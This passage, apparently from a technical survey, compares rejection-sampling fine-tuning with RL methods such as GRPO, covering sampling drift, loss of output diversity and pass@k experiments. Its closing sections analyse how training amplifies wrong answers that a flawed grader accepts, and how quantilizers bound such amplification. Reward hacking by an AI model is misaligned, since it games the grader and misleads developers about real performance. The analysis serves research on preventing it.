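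Best-of-n selection compounds faster. If F(y) is the probability that a base-model output scores below y, the best of n outputs scores below y with probability F(y)^n. Selecting the best of n from that distribution gives F(y)^(n²), and k rounds give F(y)^(n^k). Three rounds of best-of-4 therefore give the same distribution as one round of best-of-64. The KL divergence from the base model rises from 0.64 nats after the first round to 3.17 after the third. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to avoid drawing large groups of samples. If the model fits each round's target exactly, the three rounds together use 12 samples per training example, while direct best-of-64 uses 64.

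This compounding helps when the grader is binary and ties are broken at random. If the base model solves a prompt 1% of the time, three rounds of best-of-4 raise the success rate to 4%, then 15%, then 47%, and the correct answers keep their relative probabilities.

| Rule applied in each round | After k exact rounds, proportional to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Binary grader or fixed score threshold | a(y) if accepted, otherwise 0 | Filtered model, reached in round 1 |
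| Weight w(y) | a(y) w(y)^k | Base model restricted to the highest weight |
| Best of n, no ties | a(y) F(y)^(n^k − 1) | Highest-scoring output |
| Keep the top tenth | a(y) if in the top 10^(−k), otherwise 0 | Highest-scoring outputs |

Small differences in the filtering rule can have large effects over repeated rounds. Keeping every output that scores above 0.8 narrows the distribution no further after the first round, but keeping the top tenth each time leaves only the top thousandth of the original distribution after three rounds.

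### Sampling drift

Real rounds use a limited number of samples. Suppose each round supplies N accepted outputs for a prompt, and the refitted model reproduces their frequencies exactly. Now draw two outputs from the refitted model. With probability 1/N, both are copies of the same training sample and so are identical. Otherwise they are copies of two independent samples from the previous round's target. If D_t is the expected probability that two outputs differ after round t, then

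D_(t+1) = (1 − 1/N) D_t.

With N = 8 accepted samples per round, the chance that two outputs differ falls to about 26% of its original value after ten rounds, on average. With N = 1,000, it stays at 99%. In the five-answer example, two outputs of the filtered model differ 64% of the time, and ten rounds with N = 8 reduce this to 17% on average.

A perfect grader does not prevent this loss, because after the first round there are no wrong answers left to reject. The model loses variety when a correct answer happens not to be sampled. Answer 1 has a 17% chance of being absent from the first eight accepted samples, and if it is absent, a model that fits those samples exactly can never produce it again. Biologists use the same calculation for genetic drift in small populations.

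The expected probability of each correct answer stays constant from round to round. After enough rounds, each run ends on a single answer, which is answer 1 in 20% of runs, answer 2 in 44% and answer 3 in 36%. An average over many runs would still match the filtered model's proportions, so a researcher would see the collapse only in individual runs. This pattern fits GX-Chen and colleagues' RL runs with two equally rewarded integers, which apparently did not all collapse onto the same number.

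The formula models sampling drift and isn't a measurement of any language model. It probably overstates the loss. Two long solutions almost always differ in wording, so D is informative only if it refers to kinds of solution, such as proofs by induction and by contradiction. A neural network also doesn't exactly reproduce the frequencies in its training samples. If a method is missing from one prompt's samples, the model may still learn it from other prompts. Restarting each round from the original weights, as STaR does, could restore some probability to a lost method. RAFT, as Xiong and colleagues define it, continues from the current weights, so it doesn't have this way to restore a method.

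The closest experiment, in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026), used GRPO to train a toy model that started with equal probabilities for all outputs. The model ended up producing only one of the correct outputs, and sampling noise determined which. Drift alone can't fully explain this result, because policy-gradient training also amplifies an imbalance once noise has created it.

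### The five-answer example after its first step

To isolate that amplification, remove the noise and follow the expected policy gradient in very small steps. The model has one adjustable score per answer, there is no KL penalty, and m is again the current success rate. Each step of size η raises a correct answer's score by η π(y)(1 − m), so an answer that is already more probable gains more. The log-ratio between answers 2 and 1 changes by

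η (1 − m)( π(2) − π(1) ).

This is positive from the start, and the gap between the two probabilities then widens. Lochab, Li and Zhang prove a similar result for GRPO, where the expected change in the log-ratio is proportional to the gap.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Both wrong answers | Answer 2 : answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.500 | 2.2 |
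| Policy gradient, 90% correct | 0.101 | 0.509 | 0.291 | 0.100 | 5.1 |
| Policy gradient, 99% correct | 0.038 | 0.781 | 0.170 | 0.010 | 20 |
| Policy gradient, 99.9% correct | 0.010 | 0.938 | 0.051 | 0.001 | 95 |
| Fixed forward-KL target, at the end | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0 | 2.2 |

By the time the model is right 90% of the time, answer 1 is no more likely than at the start, and almost all of the gain has gone to answers 2 and 3. If training continues indefinitely, answer 2's probability approaches 1. This happens because exp(−score) falls at the same rate for every correct answer but starts at different values. If each score starts at the logarithm of the answer's probability, exp(−score) starts at 10 for answer 1, 4.5 for answer 2 and 5.6 for answer 3. Answer 2's value approaches zero first, so its score goes to infinity while the other two correct answers' scores are still finite.

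Going from 99% to 99.9% correct takes several times as many steps as reaching 99%, so a run that stops early keeps more variety.

Sampling makes the later stages worse. In a batch of eight, an answer with a probability of 0.01 has only an 8% chance of appearing, and if it doesn't appear, its score gets no direct support. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a similar effect in RL with a KL penalty and calls it selection bias. In the paper's model, the trainer rewards only correct outputs that appeared in a sample from the base model. With eight samples from the five-answer base model, answer 2 appears at least once 86% of the time and answer 1 only 57%. The paper also describes a "reinforcement bias", in which correct outputs gain in proportion to their base-model probability. This leaves the ratios between correct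 outputs unchanged, so only selection bias favours one correct answer over another in the sense used here.

Training towards the fixed filtered model instead changes each answer's score by η(p\*(y) − π(y)) per step. The ratio of answer 2 to answer 1 also rises at first, to about 2.8, but returns to 2.2 as answer 2 approaches its target and answer 1 catches up.

Iterated RFT lies between these two cases, depending on how long each round trains. If every round fits its data closely, the ratio returns to its starting value before the next round begins. If the developer instead stops the first round when the ratio is 2.8, the second round's accepted samples have that ratio, which becomes the new target. With a single small step per round, iterated RFT follows the policy gradient towards answer 2. Drawing fresh samples more often therefore wastes fewer of them on failures but gives up some of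 the fixed target's protection.

### Easy and hard reasoning paths

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same question for answers with several steps. It models reasoning as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. An easy path uses only steps that the base model often takes, and a hard path includes at least one that it rarely takes. Some problems can be solved only by a hard path.

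Without a KL penalty, plain policy gradient, RAFT, PPO and GRPO all provably drive the probability of every hard path towards zero if training continues long enough. PPO is an older policy-gradient algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping. The proof uses exact expected gradients, so the result doesn't depend on sampling noise.

They then trained a small simulated chain. The last column of the table is the hard paths' share of all valid paths.

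| | Easy valid paths | Hard valid paths | Invalid paths | Hard share of valid paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 27% |
| Plain policy gradient | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 4% |
| RAFT | 95.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2% |
| PPO | 91.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 6% |
| Policy gradient that discards already likely paths | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% | 26% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% | 26% |

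RAFT and the RL methods without a KL penalty narrowed the model to a similar extent, as the policy-gradient view predicts. Discarding likely paths and adding a KL penalty both kept the share of hard paths close to its original value, but about a third of the resulting paths were still invalid. The comparison doesn't show whether either remedy would preserve the hard paths at the accuracy the other methods reached.

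The model assumes that more probable valid paths give the right answer more often. In the simulation, the easy path is correct on about 73% of problems, while the best hard paths are correct on 13%. The reward is therefore graded in effect, and even exact filtering would multiply the easy path's advantage over the best hard paths by 5.5 in every round. So the result doesn't show that repeated filtering suppresses a rare method that is just as reliable as a common one.

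Bu and colleagues also assume that RAFT's gradient passes through the sampling step as well as the log-probability. This multiplies each accepted step's gradient by 1 + log p, where p is the step's probability. They say this factor is why RAFT widens the gap more than plain policy gradient does. Ordinary RAFT treats the accepted samples as fixed data, so it doesn't have this factor. The factor would also be negative for any step with a probability below 0.37, so training would make those accepted steps less likely. Without it, RAFT on fresh samples has the same expected gradient as plain policy gradient, and the theorem for policy gradient still applies. Bu and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to large models.

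### Unlimited updates from one difference in reward

In the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn suggest that the form of the RL update may contribute to mode collapse. They consider a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding" (reward 1) or "party" (reward 0.5), which start out equally likely. The baseline is an estimate of the average reward that starts at 0. In the simplest version, each new reward replaces the old estimate.

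The model first writes "wedding", which has an advantage of +1, and the baseline becomes 1. It then writes "party", which has an advantage of −0.5, and the baseline falls to 0.5. The next "wedding" has an advantage of +0.5, although there is no new information about weddings. Over these three steps, the probability of "wedding" rises from 50% to 73%, 82% and 88%, and it continues towards 100% as the two words alternate.

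Their remedy gives each word its own baseline, equal to the trainer's current prediction of that word's reward. Updates stop once the predictions are correct. By then, each word's score has risen by exactly its reward, and "wedding" has a probability of about 62%. In this example, the result is the reward-tilted distribution with β = 1, which a KL penalty would also produce.

One reply to the post argues that the baseline fluctuates because of the estimate's learning rate, and that insufficient exploration causes the collapse, not this fluctuation. The reply is right that collapse doesn't require the fluctuation, because with an exact average as the baseline, "wedding" has a positive advantage as long as "party" has any probability. But better exploration wouldn't prevent collapse, because always writing "wedding" maximizes expected reward.

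If both words earned a reward of 1, the baseline would settle at 1 and the updates would stop. Turner and Einhorn's example therefore concerns graded rewards. Its counterpart in filtering is the weight w(y)^k, where every round applies the same difference in score again. In the five-answer example, the distribution narrows among equally correct answers because each answer's gain depends on its current probability, not because their scores differ.

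They have little experimental evidence. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tiny transformer trained with PPO quickly settled on the best fixed pattern of moves. With the new baseline, it kept mixing its moves, but the results varied between trials and the model may have been drifting towards random play. Turner added that later evidence had led him to think RL from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed when he wrote the argument.

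### What carries over from a single round

Training on a fixed target penalizes the model for dropping a correct answer, but this penalty disappears when each round's data come only from the newest model. Repeated rounds still preserve the base model's probability ratios among correct answers if the grader is binary and consistent, each round has many accepted samples, and the model fits them closely. With graded scores, even exact rounds preserve these ratios only among outputs with equal scores. No exact round can lower success, however many rounds came before it.

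A developer can retain part of the fixed target by including old data in each round. Ferbach and colleagues studied rounds that mix newly selected samples with samples from a fixed reference distribution. If the reference supplies half of the data and the model fits the mixture exactly, every output keeps at least half of its reference probability after any number of rounds. If the reference is the unfiltered base model, the trained model also keeps some of the base model's wrong answers. Using only the base model's accepted samples as the reference avoids this. With exact fits, the probability of answer 1 in the five-answer example would then never fall below 0.10, and any departure from the filtered model would halve in each round.

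## What experiments show about output diversity

If filtering preserves a model's variety and RL narrows it, a model trained by RFT should solve more problems over many attempts than one trained by RL. A direct comparison can test this but can't explain the result, because the two methods usually differ in which divergence they minimise, how fresh their samples are and how they use rejected samples. Some experiments change only one of these factors, so they give better evidence about causes.

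### The direction of the divergence

In their theorem-proving experiments, Kruszewski and colleagues varied the divergence and held the other two factors fixed. Their base model has 7 billion parameters and writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics. They took about 10,000 solvable theorems, held out 200 for testing, and trained for 200 steps with 512 newly sampled proofs per step. Failed proofs contributed to the updates at every value of α. After training, they sampled 256 proofs of each test theorem.

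They also measured the entropy of the tactics in the proofs. A tactic is a Lean command that turns a goal into simpler ones, so this entropy reflects how many ways the model has of approaching a proof.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Tactic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 |
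| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 2.13 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 2.04 |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 1.88 |
| α = 0.999 (near reverse KL) | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 |

Each test theorem counts for half a point. With a single attempt per theorem, GRPO scored almost 15 points higher than the base model. But the base model overtook it by the sixteenth attempt and had proved 11 more theorems after 256. Kruszewski and colleagues examined one theorem closely and found that the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. The run with α = 0.25 proved the most theorems over 256 attempts. Its lead of 4 theorems over the base model could easily be chance, though its lead of 15 over GRPO is less likely to be.

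These results suggest that the direction of KL matters, but the low-α models also improved much less on single attempts, and a model that stays close to the base model will keep most of its variety under any method. GRPO and α = 0.96 make a fairer comparison because their pass@1 is almost the same. The α = 0.96 model proved 10 more theorems than GRPO over 256 attempts and used more varied tactics. But raising α to 0.97 lost 9 of those theorems while barely changing the objective, so noise between runs may account for much of the gap.

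GRPO with a strong KL penalty gave nearly the same accuracy and coverage as α = 0, and GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs came close to α = 0.9. A developer can therefore trade accuracy for coverage without switching to forward KL. However, GX-Chen and colleagues pointed out that GRPO's way of estimating the penalty may penalise forward KL by accident, so the penalised run may have been closer to forward KL than it seems.

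The strong penalty seems to have preserved coverage by slowing the model's departure from the base model during training, so its success doesn't show that its target was broader than the filtered model. With β = 0.1, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct proof by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the base model proves a theorem once in a hundred tries, the target is correct over 99% of the time. The trained model was correct 60.7% of the time, so it was still far from that target.

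Lowering α also gives more weight to theorems that the model rarely proves. At the start of training, the expected update for a theorem with acceptance rate A is A^(α−1) times the ordinary policy gradient. At α = 0.25, the multiplier is about 19 times as large for a theorem with A = 0.01 as for one with A = 0.5. Tajwar and colleagues' experiments with MaxRL suggest that this kind of weighting can improve coverage without changing how the model treats different proofs of the same theorem. In the Lean runs, the effect was probably much weaker, because Kruszewski and colleagues estimated each acceptance rate from only four proofs.

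Neither the main comparison nor the full results include a plain RFT run. Although RFT minimises the same forward KL as the α = 0 method, it uses a fixed pool of base-model proofs and never trains on failures. A developer therefore can't infer from the 88.0% coverage at α = 0 how much coverage RFT would keep.

### Accepted and rejected samples

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on only accepted samples or only rejected ones. In both cases, the samples came from the model being trained, so the runs differed mainly in their use of rejected samples. The researchers used the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and sampled eight answers per problem. They then tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and two smaller competition sets, sampling 256 answers per problem.

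The accepted-only model improved on the base model at pass@1 but fell below it at pass@k for k above 8. The rejected-only model beat the base model at small k and roughly matched or beat it at k = 256. Its pass@1 was comparable to that of GRPO and PPO, although it had never trained on a correct answer. GRPO and PPO generally scored below the base model at k = 256.

Entropy on the test problems followed the same order. It dropped quickly when training used only accepted samples, declined more gradually with GRPO and PPO, and stayed close to the base model's level when training used only rejected samples. This is strong evidence against the claim that imitating accepted answers preserves variety, at least when the samples come from the current model.

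The result is surprising because, for a single prompt, the expected updates from accepted and rejected samples point in the same direction. The difference must come from something other than the expected update, and the five-answer example suggests a possible source. In that example, we can calculate how one sampled answer changes the log-ratio between answers 2 and 1, which are both correct, when the step size is 1 and the reward is +1 or −1.

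| Sampled answer | Probability | Change in the log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 (accepted) | 0.10 | −1.12 |
| Answer 2 (accepted) | 0.22 | +0.88 |
| Answer 3 (accepted) | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Answer 4 or 5 (rejected) | 0.50 | +0.12 |

Weighted by their probabilities, accepted and rejected samples each contribute +0.06 on average. But a rejected sample always changes the ratio by the same small amount, while an accepted sample can change it by a large amount in either direction. Accepted-only training therefore adds much more noise to the balance between correct answers, which causes sampling drift. A language model has far more outputs than this calculation assumes and shares its parameters among them, so the calculation is only a possible explanation.

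Slower training may also explain part of the difference. A model that trains only on its failures learns less as it fails less often. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, its success rate on the training problems stayed lower than the other models', and it solved a problem on all eight attempts less often.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length before answering. It was trained and tested with this mode off, to see whether training could bring out an ability the model already had. Training on accepted samples alone didn't improve the model and clearly lowered pass@k on two of the three test sets. The other two methods in the table nearly matched the thinking mode on MATH.

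| Qwen3-4B on MATH | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | 94.5% | 97.8% |
| Thinking off, GRPO | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| Thinking off, rejected samples only | 94.0% | 98.0% |

GRPO doesn't always reduce coverage when it improves accuracy. Here, its coverage was slightly higher than the thinking mode's, on a test set where all of these models solve almost every problem within 64 attempts.

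Xiong and colleagues found the same effect on entropy when they compared GRPO with RAFT++, the form of iterated RFT that corrects for stale samples. Entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO in both the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. RAFT++ also moved away from the starting model faster in the early stages. They think GRPO eventually overtook RAFT++ because the RAFT++ model's entropy was so low that it had stopped producing enough different lines of reasoning to learn from.

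The reported accuracy is an average over 16 answers rather than pass@k, so the experiments don't show how many problems each model could still solve. However, the two methods ended with nearly equal accuracy on the Qwen model, so RAFT++'s lower entropy probably didn't come from making fewer mistakes.

Loosening the clipping rule can also slow the loss of entropy, even when a model trains only on accepted answers. Clipping usually takes effect once a token's probability has risen 20% since sampling. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, but one that starts at 0.9 never reaches it, because a probability can't exceed 1. Standard clipping therefore restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% in RAFT++, the Llama model's entropy stayed steadier and its results improved late in training.

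Some ways of using rejected samples also work better than others. Xiong and colleagues tested a plain policy gradient that skips any prompt whose four answers are all correct or all wrong. It scored 56.4% on the Qwen model and 28.5% on the Llama model, about the same as GRPO, and its entropy was more stable than that of the version that kept every prompt.

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, found a much larger accuracy gap between RAFT and GRPO. They trained code verifiers, which are models that read two to five candidate programs and pick the correct one without running them. The models had 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and sampled 16 answers per prompt, and every method made the same number of updates. RAFT scored about 12.6 points below GRPO at each size. With the smallest model, RAFT reached 32.3%, barely above the 32.1% expected from random guessing.

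RAFT nearly matched GRPO on one test set, in which the wrong programs passed at least 70% of the tests and so closely resembled the right one. On that set, the 14-billion-parameter models scored 65.2% with RAFT and 66.8% with GRPO. In the larger models, RAFT's training reward stopped rising and sometimes fell. Venkatkrishna and colleagues report the same instability in other variants of RAFT.

This experiment supports using rejected samples to improve accuracy but provides little evidence about diversity. There are so few possible answers that random guessing would find the correct program within eight attempts 92% of the time, which would make pass@k almost meaningless. RAFT's training loss in this study also lacked the corrections for stale samples that had closed most of the gap in Xiong and colleagues' runs, so some of the 12.6 points may come from that omission.

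### Fresh and stale samples

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested the effect of fresh samples while keeping the rejected ones. One version of GRPO made several updates on each batch, so most updates used slightly old samples.

| Correct program chosen | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fully on-policy | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| GRPO, several updates per batch | 39.0% | 55.5% | 75.3% |

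Slightly old samples lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The study also tested Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed collection of better and worse answers. DPO scored 23.3 points below GRPO in the smallest model and 6.7 points below it in the largest. Much of the gap in the smallest model came from formatting failures, since the DPO version gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time. Fresh samples helped accuracy at every size, but this study didn't measure variety either.

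*ReCo* (2026) suggests that fresh sampling can itself narrow a model's outputs. It gives two reasons why GRPO concentrates on responses that are already frequent. These responses appear in more samples and so get more reinforcement in total, much as in the five-answer example. The importance ratios also give more weight to tokens whose probability has already risen.

ReCo, the paper's method, corrects for both effects. It divides each response's update by how often the response should occur, and it gives less weight to tokens the model is already nearly certain about. ReCo had better pass@k than GRPO at large k, competitive results at small k, and a wider range of correct responses. Because ReCo is a variant of GRPO, these results show that a developer can reduce the loss of variety without giving up RL.

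Chaudhry varied how fresh the samples were in RFT, comparing one round of sampling from the base model with three rounds that each sampled from the newest model. Accuracy on the model's most probable continuation was 66.9% with one round and 70.1% with three, and pass@64 rose from 95.3% to 96.7%. The extra rounds showed no sign of reducing coverage. Three rounds may be too few for a visible loss, especially since each prompt supplied about 36 accepted samples per round on average, enough to keep sampling drift small for most prompts.

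The accuracy gain of 3.2 points is also uncertain. Chaudhry's iterated run made about 300 more updates than the single-round run and trained on more samples. Re-evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

### RFT and GRPO on the same prompts

Chaudhry's main experiment is the only one here that compares ordinary single-round RFT with GRPO and reports coverage for both. Both methods used the same counting puzzles and grader. The experiment had two prompt sets, the mixed set of 100 and a subset Chaudhry calls curated, which kept the 73 prompts that the base model had solved between one and seven times in eight tries. Chaudhry tried nine RFT settings on each prompt set to avoid comparing GRPO with a badly tuned baseline. For GRPO, Chaudhry used an existing recipe without tuning it.

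In the table, greedy accuracy is accuracy on the most probable continuation, and sampled accuracy is the average accuracy over eight random answers. Both columns cover 300 test problems, and pass@k covers the first 100.

| | Greedy | Sampled | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 42.5% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| RFT, mixed prompts | 69.6% | 54.4% | 84.9% | 96.3% |
| RFT, curated prompts | 66.9% | 51.2% | 83.0% | 95.3% |
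| Three rounds of RFT, curated | 70.1% | 58.5% | 85.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 78.8% | 77.1% | 91.5% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated prompts | 77.8% | 76.3% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| GRPO with random rewards, mixed | 47.7% | 33.6% | 74.7% | 91.0% |

On the curated prompts, GRPO led single-round RFT by 10.9 points in greedy accuracy, and three rounds of RFT narrowed that gap by 3.2 points. GRPO had more samples in this comparison, 19,200 against 14,016. On the mixed prompts, where the sample counts were equal, GRPO still led by 9.2 points. GRPO's answers were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a failure, so the true gap may be larger.

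RFT did not compensate for its lower accuracy with better coverage, although the forward-KL view predicts that it would. With runs on a third set of easy prompts included, pass@64 ranged from 94.0% to 96.3% for single-round RFT and from 95.7% to 96.7% for GRPO. No trained model exceeded the base model's 98.0%. With 100 problems, these differences amount to a few problems at most, and the base model left almost no room for improvement. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest advantage for RFT on harder tasks, but it provides no evidence for one.

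The forward-KL derivation also doesn't imply that pass@64 will stay high, because forward KL penalises a model for dropping accepted answers to the training prompts, whereas pass@64 measures success on new prompts. A model can fit its training answers well and still become worse at unfamiliar problems, particularly after nearly 2,000 updates on answers to only 100 prompts. Every puzzle also has one correct integer, so pass@64 could stay high even if the model had only one method left for reaching it.

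The run with random rewards lost more coverage than any other, with pass@64 falling to 91.0%, although rewards set by coin flip don't systematically favour any kind of answer. Noisy updates alone can apparently reduce a model's coverage, though this was a single run and the model also became less accurate.

RFT's lower accuracy is probably partly due to its training data, which contained far fewer samples per hard prompt. On average, each of the 34 hard prompts in the mixed set contributed about 17 kept samples, and each of the others about 112. RFT was also weak on hard problems in testing. On the hardest hundred test problems, the base model scored 29.0%, RFT between 23.3% and 29.7%, and GRPO between 40.7% and 58.0%. GRPO draws eight answers each time it visits a prompt, so hard prompts appear as often as easy ones. Prompts that the model has mastered also drop out of GRPO's updates.

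Removing the uninformative prompts in advance didn't help RFT, whose greedy accuracy was 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the mixed one. Curation didn't remove the skew among the remaining prompts. Chaudhry suggests limiting the number of samples per prompt, which might narrow the gap, but he didn't test it. He also acknowledges that GRPO's advantage reflects the combined effect of several differences, including its use of failed samples, its 300 rounds of fresh sampling and, on the curated prompts, a higher learning rate.

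### Combining RL with imitation

Li et al. added a forward-KL term to RL to preserve coverage. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and on writing database queries. RL with a reverse-KL penalty and RL with no penalty both reduced pass@k, often to below the base model's level. In the answers they examined, the reverse-KL model used a single style of solution, while the forward-KL model used several.

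Their method is in effect single-round RFT on easy prompts and RL on hard ones. It first samples answers from the base model to separate the prompts that model has nearly mastered from the rest. The rest get ordinary RL with no penalty. For each nearly mastered prompt, they draw one more base-model answer and keep the prompt in that group only if the answer is correct. The forward-KL term then trains the model to reproduce that answer.

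This combination beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k. Li et al. attribute the gain to the direction of the divergence, and the result supports the idea that a fixed set of accepted answers protects what the model could already do. But their method also differs from GRPO in where the samples come from and in no longer pursuing reward on the easy prompts, and either difference could improve coverage by itself.

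Their finding that a reverse-KL penalty doesn't preserve pass@k also appears to conflict with the Lean results, where GRPO with a strong penalty had slightly more coverage than the base model. The studies used different tasks and models, but the strength of the penalty may matter more than either.

*OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes another combination, for a recommendation model. Its developers trained a separate GRPO model for each domain and found that RL made the models concentrate on a small set of items. They then fine-tuned a single general model on filtered samples from these specialised models. This RFT stage did more to widen the range of good candidates than to improve the top recommendation. Because the filtered data came from several teachers, some of the added variety may come from combining them rather than from filtering.

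### Which factor each comparison changes

The table lists what differs between the two sides of each comparison. "Coverage" means pass@k at the largest k the study reported.

| Comparison | Divergence | Freshness | Rejected samples | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruszewski and colleagues: low α and high α | Differs | Same | Same | Better coverage at low α |
| Zhu and colleagues: accepted only and rejected only | Same | Same | Differs | Better coverage with rejected only |
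| Xiong and colleagues: RAFT++ and GRPO | Same | Same | Differs | Entropy falls faster with RAFT++ |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues: RAFT and GRPO | Same | Same | Differs | Not measured |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues: GRPO with old and new samples | Same | Differs | Same | Not measured |
| Chaudhry: one and three rounds of RFT | Same | Differs | Same | Similar coverage |
| Chaudhry: RFT and GRPO | Differs | Differs | Differs | Similar coverage |
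| Li et al.: added forward-KL term and GRPO | Differs | Differs | Differs | Better coverage with forward KL |

None of these experiments compares GRPO with RFT on a fixed pool in a task where coverage has room to change. The Lean theorems would suit this comparison because, even with 256 attempts per theorem, the base model fails on 27 of the 200 test theorems and the GRPO model fails on 38. A fair test would sample the same number of proof attempts per theorem for RFT, limit how many accepted proofs the easy theorems contribute, and compare the two models at checkpoints with equal pass@1. A third run, with accepted proofs sampled afresh at every step, would show whether any advantage of RFT came from its fixed target.

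## Whether filtering protects against reward hacking

A filter can only select from the base model's outputs. If the base model rarely produces wrong answers that the grader accepts, such answers should stay fairly rare after filtering, and some researchers therefore consider filtering safer than RL. The arithmetic supports this reasoning for a single round with a binary grader. However, KL-penalised RL with the same grader has almost the same target distribution, and the guarantee applies to that distribution rather than to the trained network.

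### The bound on a single round

Filtering divides the probability of each accepted output by the acceptance rate A, so no output becomes more than 1/A times as probable as it was under the base model. The same limit applies to the probability of any group of outputs and to the average of any quantity that is never negative, such as harm. If the base model's outputs cause an average harm of c, the filtered model's outputs cause an average harm of at most c/A, even if nobody can measure it.

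Suppose that 19% of the base model's answers to some prompt are correct, 1% are wrong but accepted by the grader, and the other 80% are rejected. The acceptance rate is 20%, so filtering multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by five. Accuracy rises from 19% to 95%, and reward hacks rise from 1% to 5%.

KL-penalised RL with this grader multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and hacks by the same factor, so hacks again make up 5% of accepted outputs. At β = 0.2, hacks make up 4.9% of all outputs under the tilted target, and this share approaches 5% as β shrinks. If training could reach either target exactly, a developer would gain no protection by choosing RFT over RL.

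A limit on the KL divergence alone gives weaker protection than the filter does. The filtered model in this example has a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.61 nats, from the base model. Another model with the same divergence could hack about 50% of the time, because KL averages over all outputs and so allows a large increase in the probability of a few of them.

Without a KL penalty, the RL objective doesn't determine the share of hacks, which then depends on how the base model spreads its probability over individual texts. One example uses the expected policy gradient, with one adjustable score per text and the rejected 80% spread evenly over 800 texts. If the correct 19% is a single text, hacks fall to about 0.1% of outputs by the time 90% of outputs pass. If the correct 19% is split evenly among 190 texts, while the hack is always the same text, hacks make up 87% of outputs when 90% pass. This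 happens because the score of each passing text rises in proportion to its probability, and the hack starts out ten times as probable as any single correct text.

A stock phrase that a reward model scores too highly resembles the second case. The calculation probably overstates the danger, because training a real language model on one correct answer also makes similar answers more likely. The same danger applies to iterated RFT with a single small step per round.

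### Hard prompts and common hacks

The factor 1/A is largest where the base model rarely succeeds, so the bound is weakest on hard prompts.

| Base model on the prompt | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Largest possible increase (1/A) | Hacks after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right | 19% | 1% | 5 times | 5% |
| Rarely right | 1% | 1% | 50 times | 50% |
| Almost never right | 0.1% | 1% | 91 times | 91% |
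| Often hacks | 5% | 15% | 5 times | 75% |

The base model hacks equally often in the first three rows, but hacks make up most of the accepted outputs once correct answers are rarer than hacks. In the last row, the filter's limit is as tight as in the first, but it doesn't help because the base model already hacks often.

The share of hacks in the training data also depends on how the prompts are weighted. If a developer pools all accepted samples from the first and third prompts, about 9% of the training texts are hacks. Giving each prompt equal total weight raises this share to 48%. Equal weighting improved coverage in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments with MaxRL, where the graders were largely reliable. With a flawed grader, however, it also gives more weight to the prompts where an accepted answer is most likely to be a hack.

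### Quantilizers

A similar bound appears in earlier work on AI agents with faulty goals. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility may pick one that causes harms the utility function leaves out. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A q-quantilizer takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by expected utility, and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

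Taylor proved that a q-quantilizer has at most 1/q times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. A quantilizer also achieves the highest expected utility of any strategy with the same limit on cost. Because the limit must hold for every possible cost function, no action can be more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the trusted distribution. The best strategy is then to raise the top-ranked actions to that ceiling and drop the rest.

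If RFT keeps the top tenth of outputs for each prompt, its target is a 0.1-quantilizer with the base model as the trusted distribution. With a binary grader, the acceptance rate A replaces the fixed fraction q, but A varies from prompt to prompt and the developer doesn't choose it. RFT is a practical approximation to a quantilizer, although *Quantilization*, an entry in a forum's reference pages, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

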